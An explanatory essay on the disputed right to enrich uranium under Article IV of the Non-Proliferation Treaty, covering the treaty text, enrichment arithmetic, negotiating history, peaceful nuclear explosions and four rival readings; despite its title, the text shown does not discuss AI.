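# The disputed right to enrich uranium under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and what it implies for AI red lines

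## What does the treaty promise, and why does enrichment matter?

Article IV of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, preserves an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. It does not mention uranium enrichment, the industrial process that makes fuel for most power reactors and can also make the explosive material for a bomb. Iran, Western governments and a large group of developing states have disagreed for decades over whether the right includes enrichment, and no court or conference has settled the matter.

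The treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, and its parties made it permanent in 1995. Almost every state belongs to it. Grenada Chronicle's *Iran refutes UN chief's claim that NPT caps enrichment* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article, lists five states outside it: India, Pakistan, Israel, South Sudan and North Korea.

### Two classes of state

The treaty has eleven articles, which the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) reproduces in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. They divide the parties into two classes. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five parties meet that definition: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state and would remain one even if it tested a bomb today.

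Under Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help non-nuclear-weapon states make them. Under Article II, the other parties promise not to receive such weapons, "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them, or seek help in making them. Both articles also cover any other nuclear explosive device, whatever its purpose. The treaty doesn't define "manufacture", so it doesn't specify when preparation becomes a breach. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament, but sets no fixed deadline. Article X allows a party to leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. Iranian members of parliament were debating withdrawal in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

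Article III provides the means of checking compliance with Article II. Each non-nuclear-weapon state must conclude an agreement to accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which both promotes and inspects civilian nuclear technology. Under these safeguards, the state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the declarations against what they find to make sure that none has been diverted to weapons. Safeguards cover all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities, at home or under its control elsewhere. Article III also bars every party from exporting nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to produce it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless safeguards will apply. To protect the inspected state, safeguards must comply with Article IV and avoid hampering economic or technological development.

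Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, describe the premise of inspections as deterrence through timely detection. Inspectors, who do not guard a plant or hold its keys, should notice misuse early enough for governments to stop it by political means.

Diplomats often call this exchange of promises a bargain, but how literally to take the word is disputed. The law professor Daniel Joyner treats the treaty as a contract in which non-proliferation, peaceful use and disarmament are equal parts. Norman Wulf, who led the US delegation to a treaty conference in 2000, rejects that view in *Misinterpreting the NPT*, his review of Joyner's book in Arms Control Today. He points out that Articles I and II contain unqualified commitments, while Articles IV and VI rely on looser terms such as "facilitate" and "effective measures". He also argues that non-nuclear-weapon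 states gain security from their neighbours' promises, so they did not give up the bomb simply as a favour to the five.

The parties meet at review conferences, normally every five years, to examine how the treaty is working. They adopt their conclusions by consensus. The draft rules in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) allow a two-thirds vote only after all efforts at consensus have failed. The Non-Aligned Movement (NAM), a group of about 120 mostly developing states, submits joint positions at these meetings.

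### Article IV, phrase by phrase

The first paragraph of Article IV begins "Nothing in this Treaty shall be interpreted as affecting" the right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Lawyers call this a savings clause because it protects the right from the rest of the treaty. *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* (Goodman, 2026) concludes that the treaty recognises a right states already had as sovereigns, and neither grants nor enlarges it. Mark Goodman worked on the treaty for the US State Department for three decades, so his account is informed but comes from one side of the argument.

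The right is "inalienable", which normally means its holder cannot give it away or lose it, but the same sentence of the treaty attaches a condition. The right belongs to "all the Parties to the Treaty", which covers both classes of state.

They may "develop research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes". Much of the argument is about what "production" means. On a narrow view it means producing energy in a reactor, while a broad view takes in the industry behind the reactor, including the making of fuel, and so covers enrichment. The drafters named no technology, although some governments asked them to.

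The next phrase, "without discrimination," is odd in a treaty that divides states into two classes. It can be read to mean that the division applies only to weapons. The text does not say what would count as discrimination or who must not discriminate.

The right must be exercised "in conformity with Articles I and II", so it does not protect a programme aimed at a bomb. The phrase leaves out Article III, but that article's inspection duties bind non-nuclear-weapon states anyway. Goodman treats the right as subject to those duties, so in his view it does not protect a secret programme either.

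In Article IV's second paragraph, all parties promise to "facilitate" the "fullest possible exchange" of nuclear equipment, materials and know-how, and each has a right to take part in it. Those in a position to do so must also contribute to the development of peaceful uses, with particular regard to poorer regions. Goodman accepts that this paragraph creates obligations but denies that it entitles anyone to a particular machine or design. The word "possible" also gives suppliers considerable discretion. Many developing countries answer that the fullest possible exchange should include the technology for making fuel.

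### How enrichment works

Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235. Only uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction by itself, and most reactors need a higher concentration of it than natural uranium contains. Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, puts the best concentration for today's common reactors at around 5%. Weapon designers prefer more than 90%. The IAEA calls uranium below 20% low-enriched and above 20% highly enriched.

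The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them by their small difference in mass. The plant turns the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feeds it into a tall cylinder spinning at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The heavier molecules press toward the wall, leaving the gas nearer the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. One stream carries the richer gas to the next machine, and another carries the poorer gas back.

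A single centrifuge enriches little uranium, and only slightly, so operators connect many in a cascade, in series to raise the concentration and in parallel to raise the flow. According to Wood and colleagues, even first-generation centrifuges need only 30 to 40 stages to reach weapons-grade uranium. Gaseous diffusion, the older method, needs far more stages because each one separates the isotopes so weakly.

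The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Each holds only a few grams of gas, which an operator can flush out in less than an hour. Operators can feed the product of a reactor-fuel cascade back into it and start producing highly enriched uranium within days, a method called batch recycling. Engineers can also re-pipe the machines into a longer, narrower cascade, which takes more time to set up but is more efficient. Inspectors at the site might well see either change, but governments might still lack the time to respond before the state had enough material for a bomb.

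The size of civilian enrichment plants makes this worse, because power reactors use a lot of fuel. By Holdren's figures, a large reactor needs about 20,000 kilograms of uranium enriched to 5% each year, which takes about 2,900 modern centrifuges to produce. A plant with this ordinary civilian justification could instead use the same centrifuges to enrich enough uranium each year for about 15 bombs of the simplest design, or about 30 of a more efficient one.

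The other difficulty is that centrifuge plants are easy to hide. A plant uses about as much power per square metre as a food services building and leaks almost no gas, so Wood and colleagues judge it impractical to find one whose location is not already known.

An enrichment plant is poor evidence of what its owner intends, because states have civilian reasons for wanting one. Buying enrichment abroad is usually cheaper, but a foreign supplier can refuse to sell. Wood and colleagues calculate that even if home enrichment cost three times the market price, nuclear electricity would cost less than 10% more, which they call a small premium for energy security.

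### A worked example

Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). The measure depends on the quantities and concentrations of uranium going in and coming out, and not on the type of machine. It uses a value function that the physicist Paul Dirac derived, in which *x* is the fraction of uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

For *F* kilograms of feed, *P* of product and *W* of waste, known as tails, the work is:

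SWU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F)

No uranium disappears on the way, so F/P = (x_P − x_W) / (x_F − x_W), and W = F − P.

With natural feed at 0.711% and tails at 0.3%, one kilogram of product at 3.67%, the ceiling Iran accepted in a 2015 agreement, requires 8.20 kilograms of feed and leaves 7.20 kilograms of tails. The value function gives 3.03 for the product, 5.77 for the tails and 4.87 for the feed. The work, calculated from unrounded figures, is 3.03 + 41.55 − 39.92 = 4.66 SWU.

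Producing one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90% takes 192.9 separative work units (SWU), far more than a kilogram of reactor-grade uranium takes, but it also contains more uranium-235, 0.9 kilograms compared with 0.0367. Per kilogram of uranium-235, the reactor-grade material takes 127 SWU and the weapons-grade material takes 214. Enriching uranium to reactor grade is therefore already 59% of the work of enriching it to weapons grade.

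| Uranium-235 in product | Natural uranium per kg of product | SWU per kg of product | SWU per kg of uranium-235 | Share of the work for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.67% | 8.2 kg | 4.66 | 127 | 59% |
| 20% | 47.9 kg | 38.3 | 192 | 89% |
| 60% | 145.3 kg | 125.4 | 209 | 97% |
| 90% | 218.2 kg | 192.9 | 214 | 100% |

The early enrichment steps take so much work because they remove most of the unwanted uranium-238, leaving very little material to process in the later steps. In natural uranium, about 141 kilograms of material contain one kilogram of uranium-235. At 3.67% enrichment, 27 kilograms contain the same amount. At 20% it takes 5 kilograms, and at 60% less than 2.

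These percentages assume an ideal cascade with no processing losses and the same 0.3% tails at every stage. They also leave out the work already done to enrich the uranium-235 that goes to waste in the second round of enrichment. Holdren includes that work and finds that 5% fuel represents 71% of the work needed for 93% uranium. His method would raise the 3.67% figure from 59% to about 64% and barely change the figure for 60%.

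By some accounts, uranium enriched to 60% has already had 99% of the enrichment work needed to make it weapons-grade. Goldston (2026), in *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, gets the same figure for the 440.9 kilograms that Iran held in June 2025, with about 55,330 separative work units (SWU) already done and 564 to go. The 564 is consistent with a plant that leaves its tails, the depleted leftover, at about 20% uranium-235, which saves work but wastes some of the uranium-235. Stripping the tails to 0.3% would take roughly 1,330 SWU and yield more weapons-grade material. Either way, the remaining step is short. Goldston estimates that one cascade of 175 Iranian centrifuges could produce enough for a weapon every 25 days.

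The arithmetic also explains Wood and colleagues' estimate that a state would reach weapons-grade uranium about three times faster from a stock of reactor-grade material than from natural uranium. Producing a kilogram of uranium enriched to 90% takes about 69 SWU starting from 3.67% material, compared with 193 starting from natural uranium, a factor of 2.8. After enrichment, the state must still turn the gas into metal and build a working device, which would take Iran between a month and a year by the estimates Holdren cites.

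### The question in dispute

Article IV does not specify a level of enrichment. In December 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that NPT members had the right to enrich to "three point something percent". Iran's mission in Vienna replied that the treaty contains no such ceiling, according to *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on 'inalienable' right to enrichment* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state outlet. Iran is correct about the ceiling. Analysts cited by Grenada Chronicle think Guterres had in mind the 2015 agreement, a separate bargain with Iran. The same article states as fact that the treaty supports a right of all signatories to enrich for peaceful purposes, but that is the point in dispute.

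Goodman finds no explicit right to enrich in the treaty but reads it as generally permitting peaceful enrichment under safeguards. If a state is free to do something only because no rule forbids it, however, other states may still press it to stop, refuse to sell it equipment, or make a deal conditional on its giving the activity up. A right that others must respect would rule out at least some of that pressure. The dispute is therefore over whether the "inalienable right" in Article IV includes a right for a non-nuclear-weapon state to enrich uranium on its own territory, for peaceful purposes and under safeguards. If it does, there is also the question of what conditions apply and what other states must do or refrain from doing because of it.

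## What did the negotiators decide about enrichment and about peaceful nuclear explosions?

The NPT's negotiators discussed enrichment several times, but the treaty neither bans it nor names it as a right. Several states also claimed a right to use nuclear explosives for digging canals or opening mines. The treaty explicitly bars non-nuclear-weapon states from acquiring these devices, but promises them the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions.

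### Where to draw the line

Most of the drafting took place in Geneva, in the Eighteen Nation Committee on Disarmament, which the American and Soviet delegates co-chaired. They started from an Irish proposal that the UN General Assembly approved unanimously in 1961. Under it, states with nuclear weapons would not hand over control of them or the information needed to make them, and other states would not manufacture or acquire control of them. Washington and Moscow both supported the resolution, according to the U.S. Department of State's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration* (2018), a declassified official history. They disagreed for years over whether it allowed a nuclear force shared among NATO allies.

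The Irish proposal offered nobody any civilian technology. Henry Sokolski, who directs the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, strongly emphasizes this in *Reviewing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (2010). He argues that the original aim was to reduce the risk of nuclear war for everyone, so states that gave up the bomb did not need reactors or fuel plants in return. He concedes that most of the treaty's framers saw it differently by 1968. By then, non-nuclear states spoke of a right to acquire nuclear weapons and asked what they would get for not exercising it.

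The word "manufacture" left open how early in the process a ban should begin. A Soviet draft of September 1965 would have forbidden states without nuclear weapons even to "prepare for the manufacture" of them. Alva Myrdal, the Swedish delegate, took up that phrase in February 1966. Mohamed Shaker, who served in Egypt's delegation during the talks, quotes her remarks in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1980). Myrdal compared manufacture to a long ladder and asked on which rung to place the block. She thought that a ban on the last step alone would come too late, and that nobody could police politicians' early thoughts or scientists' laboratory work. She asked whether the committee could find "a middle link".

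The obvious preparation to ban was the production of fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. A British delegate pointed to it in 1962 and a Burmese delegate in 1966, but the committee did not adopt the idea. An American amendment of March 1966 mentioned preparations only where one state helped another with them, and the final treaty does not mention them at all. As part of its campaign against the arsenals of the existing nuclear powers, India wanted the treaty to include a cutoff in the production of fissile material, but failed to get it.

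### How the right entered the text

The United States at first did not want an article on peaceful uses. In April 1967 West Germany asked for one in the body of the treaty, and American officials objected to including "permissive" matters because the treaty would deal only with prohibitions. Willy Brandt, the West German foreign minister, told his parliament that month that the country's future as a modern industrial state depended on the peaceful use of nuclear energy.

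To reassure Bonn, Secretary of State Dean Rusk also wrote to Brandt that the United States was prepared to enrich uranium for German reactors, subject to safeguards and its own capacity. Under such an arrangement, the United States would keep the enrichment plants and supply only the fuel. The treaty included no comparable promise.

On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts that did contain an article on peaceful uses. The sentence about the "inalienable right" was already in the article, and Shaker reports that its wording never changed. The sentence is a savings clause that names no technology, which is consistent with the American objection.

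### What counts as manufacture

Switzerland, which did not sit on the committee, sought clarity in a note to the co-chairmen in November 1967. It stated its understanding that the ban on manufacture did not cover enriching uranium, extracting plutonium from used fuel or producing heavy water, so long as the purpose was civilian. It added that the draft's co-authors could confirm this.

William Foster, who headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and led the American delegation, came closest to answering the question. When the Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked him about the issue in 1968, he replied in writing that no comprehensive definition of manufacture was possible at that time, and offered a test based on purpose. Facts indicating that an activity was meant to produce a nuclear explosive would tend to show a breach. Building a prototype would count as manufacture, as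 would making components useful only in an explosive device. Placing an activity under safeguards would help allay suspicion but would not settle whether it complied with the treaty. Lawyers call these points the Foster criteria.

Foster then listed activities that the United States would not consider violations in themselves. They included enriching uranium and stockpiling fissile material for a peaceful programme, provided that both were under safeguards. The list also included plutonium-fuelled reactors and research on plutonium metal. In Arms Control Wonk's *What Does Article IV Mean?* (2008), the physicist James Acton notes that writers usually quote only the first sentence of the criteria. He had not seen the passage on enrichment himself until he got a copy of Shaker's book. He takes Foster to mean that Article IV permits almost anything short of building a bomb, if the purpose is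 peaceful and inspectors have access.

This goes a little further than Foster did. Foster was explaining what Article II forbids, and said safeguarded enrichment would not breach it. He did not say that Article IV entitles a state to enrich or obliges other states to tolerate it. His statement is strong evidence against the claim that the treaty bans enrichment, but much weaker evidence for a right that others must respect.

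The Senate statement is also one government's explanation to its own legislature. Goodman argues that American statements carry special authority because Washington and Moscow wrote the text together and jointly decided how to answer amendments. He adds that the United States told other governments the same thing during the negotiations, but the page of Shaker's history that he cites reproduces the Senate statement. Acton finds the passage striking but accepts that a paragraph of testimony hardly settles the question.

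Weiss writes in *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* that historians of the negotiations generally accept the Foster criteria, but that it is unclear whether all the present parties do. He also considers the reference to safeguards irrelevant, because a peaceful plant that inspectors never see would breach the Article III duty to accept safeguards without amounting to the manufacture of a weapon. A test of purpose also leaves gaps. For example, Weiss cites a paper that Japan submitted in Geneva in 1975, which argued that the treaty does not explicitly prohibit weapons research short of producing a device.

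Other evidence from the time supports Foster's reading. The Dutch delegate told the General Assembly in May 1968 that suppliers should presume assistance to be peaceful if the recipient had accepted safeguards, and could refuse it only once a weapons purpose was clearly established. In declassified documents collected in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*, American officials warned that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" under the treaty, then withdraw and quickly build weapons. They would have had less reason to worry if they had thought the treaty kept states away from the necessary materials.

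### What became of the amendments

Governments proposed changes to the August draft from September 1967, and to the co-chairmen's revised January draft in early 1968. Sokolski and Squassoni (2025), in *Actually, the NPT doesn't guarantee a right to make nuclear fuel*, write that some countries tried and failed to have the treaty recognise a right to the entire fuel cycle. Goodman also reports that the drafters did not adopt amendments on fuel-cycle technology and fuel supply. Both are right that no amendment put the fuel cycle into the text, but Shaker's more detailed account shows that several of the proposals partly succeeded.

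| Government | What it asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico, September 1967 | A separate paragraph for the right, and a "duty to contribute" to other states' peaceful programmes | The right got its own paragraph; the duty became "shall also co-operate in contributing" |
| Romania, October 1967 | The words "on a basis of equality" beside "without discrimination" | Not adopted; Canada called the words redundant |
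| Brazil, October 1967 and February 1968 | A right to develop and use peaceful nuclear explosives | Not adopted |
| Nigeria, November 1967 and early 1968 | An undertaking to "facilitate" exchange, in place of a right to take part in it | The final text contains both |
| Spain, February 1968 | A reference to "the entire technology of reactors and fuels" | Not adopted |
| Italy, February 1968 | A paragraph protecting the supply of fissile material and equipment | The words "equipment" and "materials" went in; the General Assembly put a fuller promise in a resolution |

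The final treaty kept most of the substance of Mexico's proposal for a duty to provide nuclear aid, though with less emphasis, so it is misleading to call the proposal "rejected". Sokolski's 2010 account lists it among the failures. *The Mexican Amendments*, a U.S. Department of State telegram from Geneva, gives the proposed text, under which parties able to help "have the duty to contribute, according to their ability". The final treaty replaces "duty" with "shall", which still expresses an obligation, and replaces the reference to ability with "Parties to the Treaty in a position to do so". In *Report of the Representative of Mexico, Ambassador Alfonso García Robles* (1968), Mexico's chief negotiator similarly told his ministry that during the last round of talks in New York, the United States and the Soviet Union had accepted some of the changes that Latin American countries wanted.

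Nigeria had a similar experience. Its delegate argued that a right to take part in exchange meant little unless someone else was obliged to take part too. The Americans first saw no need for the change and replied that an obligation of this kind had to be general. They later accepted the change and told the General Assembly that the clause was a commitment to action as well as a right. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, described it more modestly to US senators, saying that parties would have to co-operate only as far as they were in a position to, and that reciprocity might well matter.

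States that claim a right to enrich can find better support in the outcome of Italy's proposal than in any of the failed amendments. Italy had little coal or oil and was building reactors that ran on enriched uranium, almost all of it American, so it wanted a guarantee of supply. It got two words in Article IV and a paragraph in the General Assembly resolution that commended the treaty in June 1968. The paragraph states that signatories have the right to engage in research, production and use of nuclear energy, and that they will be able to acquire fissile material as well as equipment for the "processing, use and production of nuclear material for peaceful purposes". An enrichment plant easily fits that description, but the resolution is not part of the treaty and does not name enrichment.

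### What a rejected amendment proves

Sokolski and Squassoni present the failed amendments alongside the earlier warnings about fissile material, which makes the warnings look like the reason the amendments failed. They write that diplomats from Britain, Sweden and a few developing countries argued that the treaty should not allow fuel-making because it was the danger the treaty was meant to prevent. These diplomats were assured that the subject would come up later, but it never did.

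The remarks by the British delegate, Myrdal and the Burmese delegate cannot explain why the amendments on peaceful uses failed, because they were made before the drafts of August 1967 and January 1968 that the amendments responded to. The British delegate spoke in 1962, when the committee was still discussing non-proliferation as one part of plans for general disarmament. Myrdal and the Burmese delegate spoke in 1966. Shaker's footnote dates Myrdal's speech to February 1968, during the debate on the amendments, but the meeting number places it in February 1966. She was commenting on a phrase in the Soviet draft of 1965 that later disappeared.

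The warnings show that some governments recognised the danger early, but they also count against the conclusion that Sokolski and Squassoni draw from them. If delegates told the treaty's drafters that the line should be drawn at fuel-making, and the drafters then produced a treaty without that limit, they refused to ban enrichment as well as to name it.

Drafters also reject amendments for reasons unrelated to their merits. Egypt, then called the United Arab Republic, noticed that Article II did not forbid a non-nuclear-weapon state to help another one outside the treaty build a bomb, and proposed words to close the gap. The co-authors refused, answering that the treaty already made such help a violation. Shaker suspects that they also feared further demands if they reopened the central articles. Romania's "on a basis of equality" failed because other delegates thought the text already covered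 it. A supporter of the right to enrich can say that Spain's "entire technology of reactors and fuels" failed for the same reason, and the rejection alone does not show that he is wrong.

In 2010 Sokolski was more careful. He attributed to others the argument that the rejections show unease about fuel-making, and he wrote that the negotiating record "only raises" such disputes and cannot settle them. That seems the better judgement. The failed amendments do support the narrower conclusion that suppliers refused to bind themselves to hand over any particular technology. In any case, treaty law normally treats drafting history as a supplement to the text.

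Suppliers kept to that position after the treaty opened for signature. At a conference of non-nuclear-weapon states in September 1968, Spain's delegate complained that the nuclear powers were going against the spirit of Article IV by keeping enrichment techniques to themselves. Switzerland proposed a resolution calling for effective access to secret technology, especially enrichment. It then settled for a milder text that only invited the nuclear-weapon states to tell the IAEA from time to time what they might be able to declassify.

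### Peaceful nuclear explosions

In the 1960s many engineers and governments expected to use nuclear explosives for large construction works. The United States promoted the idea and, by Sokolski's account, gave it as a reason for opposing a complete ban on nuclear tests. Other countries concluded that they would need such explosives too. Brazil's delegate told the Geneva committee in May 1967 that his country must use nuclear energy in every form, including explosives. India's delegate claimed a "sovereign right of unrestricted development". Both countries were also keeping a weapons option open, but Sokolski thinks their claims were more than a pretext. He points out that countries with no nuclear programme, such as Nigeria and Ethiopia, were just as determined not to be shut out of a field of knowledge.

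The United States held that a peaceful nuclear explosive is a nuclear weapon. When Japan suggested distinguishing the two in April 1967, Rusk's side replied that it did not see how to do so. A US paper on the draft treaty, held by the National Security Archive, called the technology "essentially indistinguishable" from that of weapons and added that a user could easily adapt a device for war. The paper proposed that the nuclear powers carry out explosions for other states, on a non-discriminatory basis, instead of giving them the devices.

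The treaty adopted this arrangement. Because Articles I and II ban other nuclear explosive devices as well as weapons, Brazil's two attempts to have Article IV include a right to them failed. In compensation, Article V requires all parties to take appropriate measures to make the potential benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions available to non-nuclear-weapon states, under international observation. The price of the explosive must be as low as possible and exclude research and development costs. A state can apply through an international body or make a deal directly with a nuclear power, which keeps control of the device throughout.

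No state ever applied for the service, and none offered it. Sokolski gives two reasons. Conventional explosives were cheaper once the cost of cleaning up radioactive debris was included, so there was no benefit to share. And states that insisted on conducting peaceful nuclear explosions were suspected of testing weapons. India, which had stayed outside the treaty, set off what it called a peaceful device in May 1974, and the United States and most other suppliers cut off much of its civilian nuclear trade in response. Brazil and Argentina at first refused to join the treaty, partly because it denied them such explosives, but they later renounced the explosives.

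The formal end of peaceful nuclear explosions under the NPT came at the review conferences. In 1995 a committee drafted a passage recording that the benefits foreseen in Article V had not materialised. The conference made the treaty permanent but could not agree on a final declaration about how it was working, so the passage stayed a draft. In 2000 the parties affirmed, in a final document adopted by consensus, that Article V is to be interpreted in the light of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, whatever their purpose. That treaty has still not come into force, and it allows a future review conference of its own parties to consider permitting peaceful explosions if every party agrees. In practice, nobody now claims a right to them under the NPT.

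### Why the claim to enrichment survived

Sokolski argues that if the parties could reinterpret Article V's promise of peaceful explosions once the benefits proved illusory, they could also read Article IV as protecting only activities that make economic sense and that inspectors can reliably safeguard. Enrichment plants in many countries would then lose their protection. The comparison shows that practice can change what a clause of the treaty amounts to. But enrichment differs from explosives in several ways that made agreement much harder.

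The 1968 treaty had already settled the main question about peaceful nuclear explosions by explicitly forbidding nuclear explosive devices. Later conferences only had to deal with its promise of explosion services, which no one had used. The treaty does not forbid enrichment, so a conference that wanted to rule it out would have to impose a new restriction.

It was also easier to agree on what a peaceful explosive was, because anyone who has one has a working bomb. Uranium enriched to 5% cannot explode until its owner does more work, which inspectors have some chance of noticing. That margin is thin, since the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactors and for bombs. But it meant that Foster's test of purpose could be applied to enrichment, and that governments could maintain that a safeguarded plant was civilian.

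While interest in peaceful nuclear explosions faded during the 1970s, more countries took up enrichment. Shaker describes a centrifuge project run by Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany, and a French-led diffusion plant with Belgium, Iran, Italy and Spain as partners. Japan had a pilot plant, and Brazil and Pakistan were planning plants. Several of these countries were non-nuclear-weapon states allied with the United States, and a rule against enrichment would have applied to them too.

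The treaty also offered these countries no substitute for enrichment. Article V promised peaceful nuclear explosion services to states that gave up the explosives themselves, but a state that gave up enrichment had to rely on foreign suppliers, chiefly the United States, whose laws could change. In 1978 Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which required other governments to renegotiate their nuclear agreements with the United States and restricted exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology. Shaker writes that the act dramatically increased worry about dependence on American fuel. That worry gave importing countries another reason to want their own enrichment plants.

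The 2000 review conference could reach consensus on peaceful nuclear explosions because by then no party had a programme of them to defend. An agreement to give up enrichment, by contrast, would have required the consent of governments that were already running enrichment plants.

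## What are the rival readings, and who holds them?

Nearly every government at an NPT meeting affirms the "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, so the affirmation reveals little about its view of enrichment. Governments disagree about whether the right covers enrichment, what it requires of other states, and what happens to it when a state breaks its safeguards agreement. Their answers fall roughly into four readings, though diplomats do not use the names given here.

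| Reading | What Article IV protects | What other states must do | After a breach of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-right | Every step of the fuel cycle, including enrichment | Share the technology and not hamper the programme | The right continues, and allegations cannot justify limits on it |
| Permission | Peaceful nuclear activity in general; safeguarded enrichment is allowed, but is not a named right | Co-operate in general terms; they may refuse to sell centrifuges and may press the state to stop enriching | Secret enrichment has no protection |
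| Conditional | Peaceful activity by states that comply with the treaty, with enrichment depending on the risk | Withhold help that could lead to a bomb | The state loses the benefits of Article IV, and others may act against its programme |
| No-right | Reactors, medicine and other uses, but not fuel-making | Nothing, as far as enrichment is concerned | No change, because enrichment never had protection |

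### The full-right reading

Iran gives the fullest statement of this reading in *The inalienable right to develop research, production and use of nuclear energy* (2024), a working paper for the 2026 review conference. Iran wrote that the right applies to "all areas of nuclear activities", including enrichment and reprocessing. It relied partly on the final documents of the 1985, 2000 and 2010 review conferences, in which the parties agreed to respect each country's fuel-cycle choices. It also concluded from the opening words of Article IV, "Nothing in this Treaty", that measures against proliferation must not restrict the right.

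The paper would require suppliers to lift their restrictions on every party that has a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force. It would also require all states to drop any proposal, explicit or implicit, that might hamper another state's plans for a full national fuel cycle. In April 2026, Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna used stronger language in *The Priorities for 2026 NPT Review Conference (4)* (2026), which describes any measure that hampers the right, even partly, as a material breach of the treaty. In treaty law, that means a violation serious enough to let other parties suspend or end their obligations.

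Iran accepts that the activity must be peaceful, but not that suspicion about a state's purpose can limit what the state does while that suspicion is unresolved. The 2024 paper would have the parties declare that no state should be prevented from exercising its rights "based on allegations of non-compliance", but it does not explain who could establish that a breach has occurred. The demand on suppliers has a similar gap, because it depends on whether a safeguards agreement is in force, not on whether the state is honouring it.

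The gap matters because of Iran's own record. The American delegate Christopher Yeaw told the review conference on 29 April 2026 that the IAEA had twice found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Yeaw's *Statement by the United States to the NPT Review Conference* (2026) adds that Iran had refused inspectors critical access to its highly enriched uranium, and information about it, for nearly a year. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the same debate that the IAEA had accounted for all of Iran's enriched uranium "up to its last gram". *Statement by H.E. Mr. Reza Najafi* (2026) describes safeguards as a discriminatory and politicised means of forcing states to give up the fuel cycle. If that is right, an adverse IAEA finding would itself be part of the pressure that the right is supposed to rule out, and it is hard to see what evidence could ever count against a state.

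### The permission reading

Goodman, the former State Department official, holds this reading, and Foster's 1968 answer to the Senate is consistent with it. On this reading, no rule forbids a safeguarded centrifuge plant, so a state can build one without anyone's approval. Other governments don't have to sell it the machines, and they may offer it fuel, money or trade not to acquire them.

This reading does not specify a penalty for a state that breaks its safeguards agreement. A secret plant falls outside the permission, because the state was required to declare it to the IAEA and allow inspections. The reading leaves unclear whether the permission still covers a second plant that the state has declared and opened to inspectors. Governments that want the state to stop enriching altogether need a further basis, such as a Security Council resolution or the state's consent.

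European governments come close to this position in practice, although their official wording would fit almost any reading. At the 2026 conference the European Union reaffirmed the right of all parties "in conformity with Articles I and II", which repeats the treaty's wording. The United Kingdom's *National Statement for Main Committee 3* (2026) sets the goal of all parties benefiting from civil nuclear technology. It would be awkward for European governments to claim that the NPT bars non-nuclear-weapon states from enriching, because Germany and the Netherlands, two such states, have built a centrifuge industry with Britain. But European governments have also objected to particular programmes. Norway, which is outside the EU, told the 2026 conference that Iran had enriched uranium to levels with no credible civilian justification, according to *NPT News in Review* (2026), a newsletter from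 the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will.

The Security Council also used the treaty's wording when it endorsed the 2015 agreement with Iran. The preamble to resolution 2231, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints, refers to the right to develop "research, production and use of nuclear energy" without mentioning enrichment, so governments that disagreed about enrichment could all vote for that wording.

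### The conditional reading

Christopher Ford, then a senior State Department official responsible for treaty compliance, set out the conditional reading for the United States at the 2005 review conference. In *NPT Article IV* (Ford 2005), he starts from the phrase "in conformity with articles I and II" and adds the safeguards duties in Article III. He argues that a state that violates those articles cannot use Article IV to shield itself from the consequences, which may include measures that other states take, together or separately, against its nuclear programme.

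Ford also reads "possible" in "fullest possible exchange" to mean that co-operation has limits. He argues that because the nuclear-weapon states must not help anyone build a bomb, they have to consider whether a sale would do so, and refuse if they think it would. On this reading, export controls, interdiction of shipments, sanctions and efforts to stop the spread of enrichment are consistent with Article IV.

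Ford told the conference that the treaty is "silent" on whether a state in good standing has a right to the full fuel cycle. He denied that any state had a right to receive the technology from others, especially technology that carries a serious proliferation risk, but he did not outright deny a right to the fuel cycle itself.

Ford and Iran disagree most sharply about when other states may act. Ford listed warning signs of a weapons purpose, including undeclared facilities, front companies, an apparently deliberate pattern of safeguards violations, and a programme that suits weapons but makes little sense for civilian use. He wanted suppliers to use these signs to check their customers' intentions. Governments would often be acting on suspicion, before the IAEA had reached a finding. In its 2024 paper, Iran asks the parties to rule this out.

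Each side has a reason for its position. Enrichment can bring a state close to a bomb before anyone proves a violation, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late. But governments have to use judgement to interpret the warning signs, and some of those governments are the suspected state's commercial competitors and military enemies.

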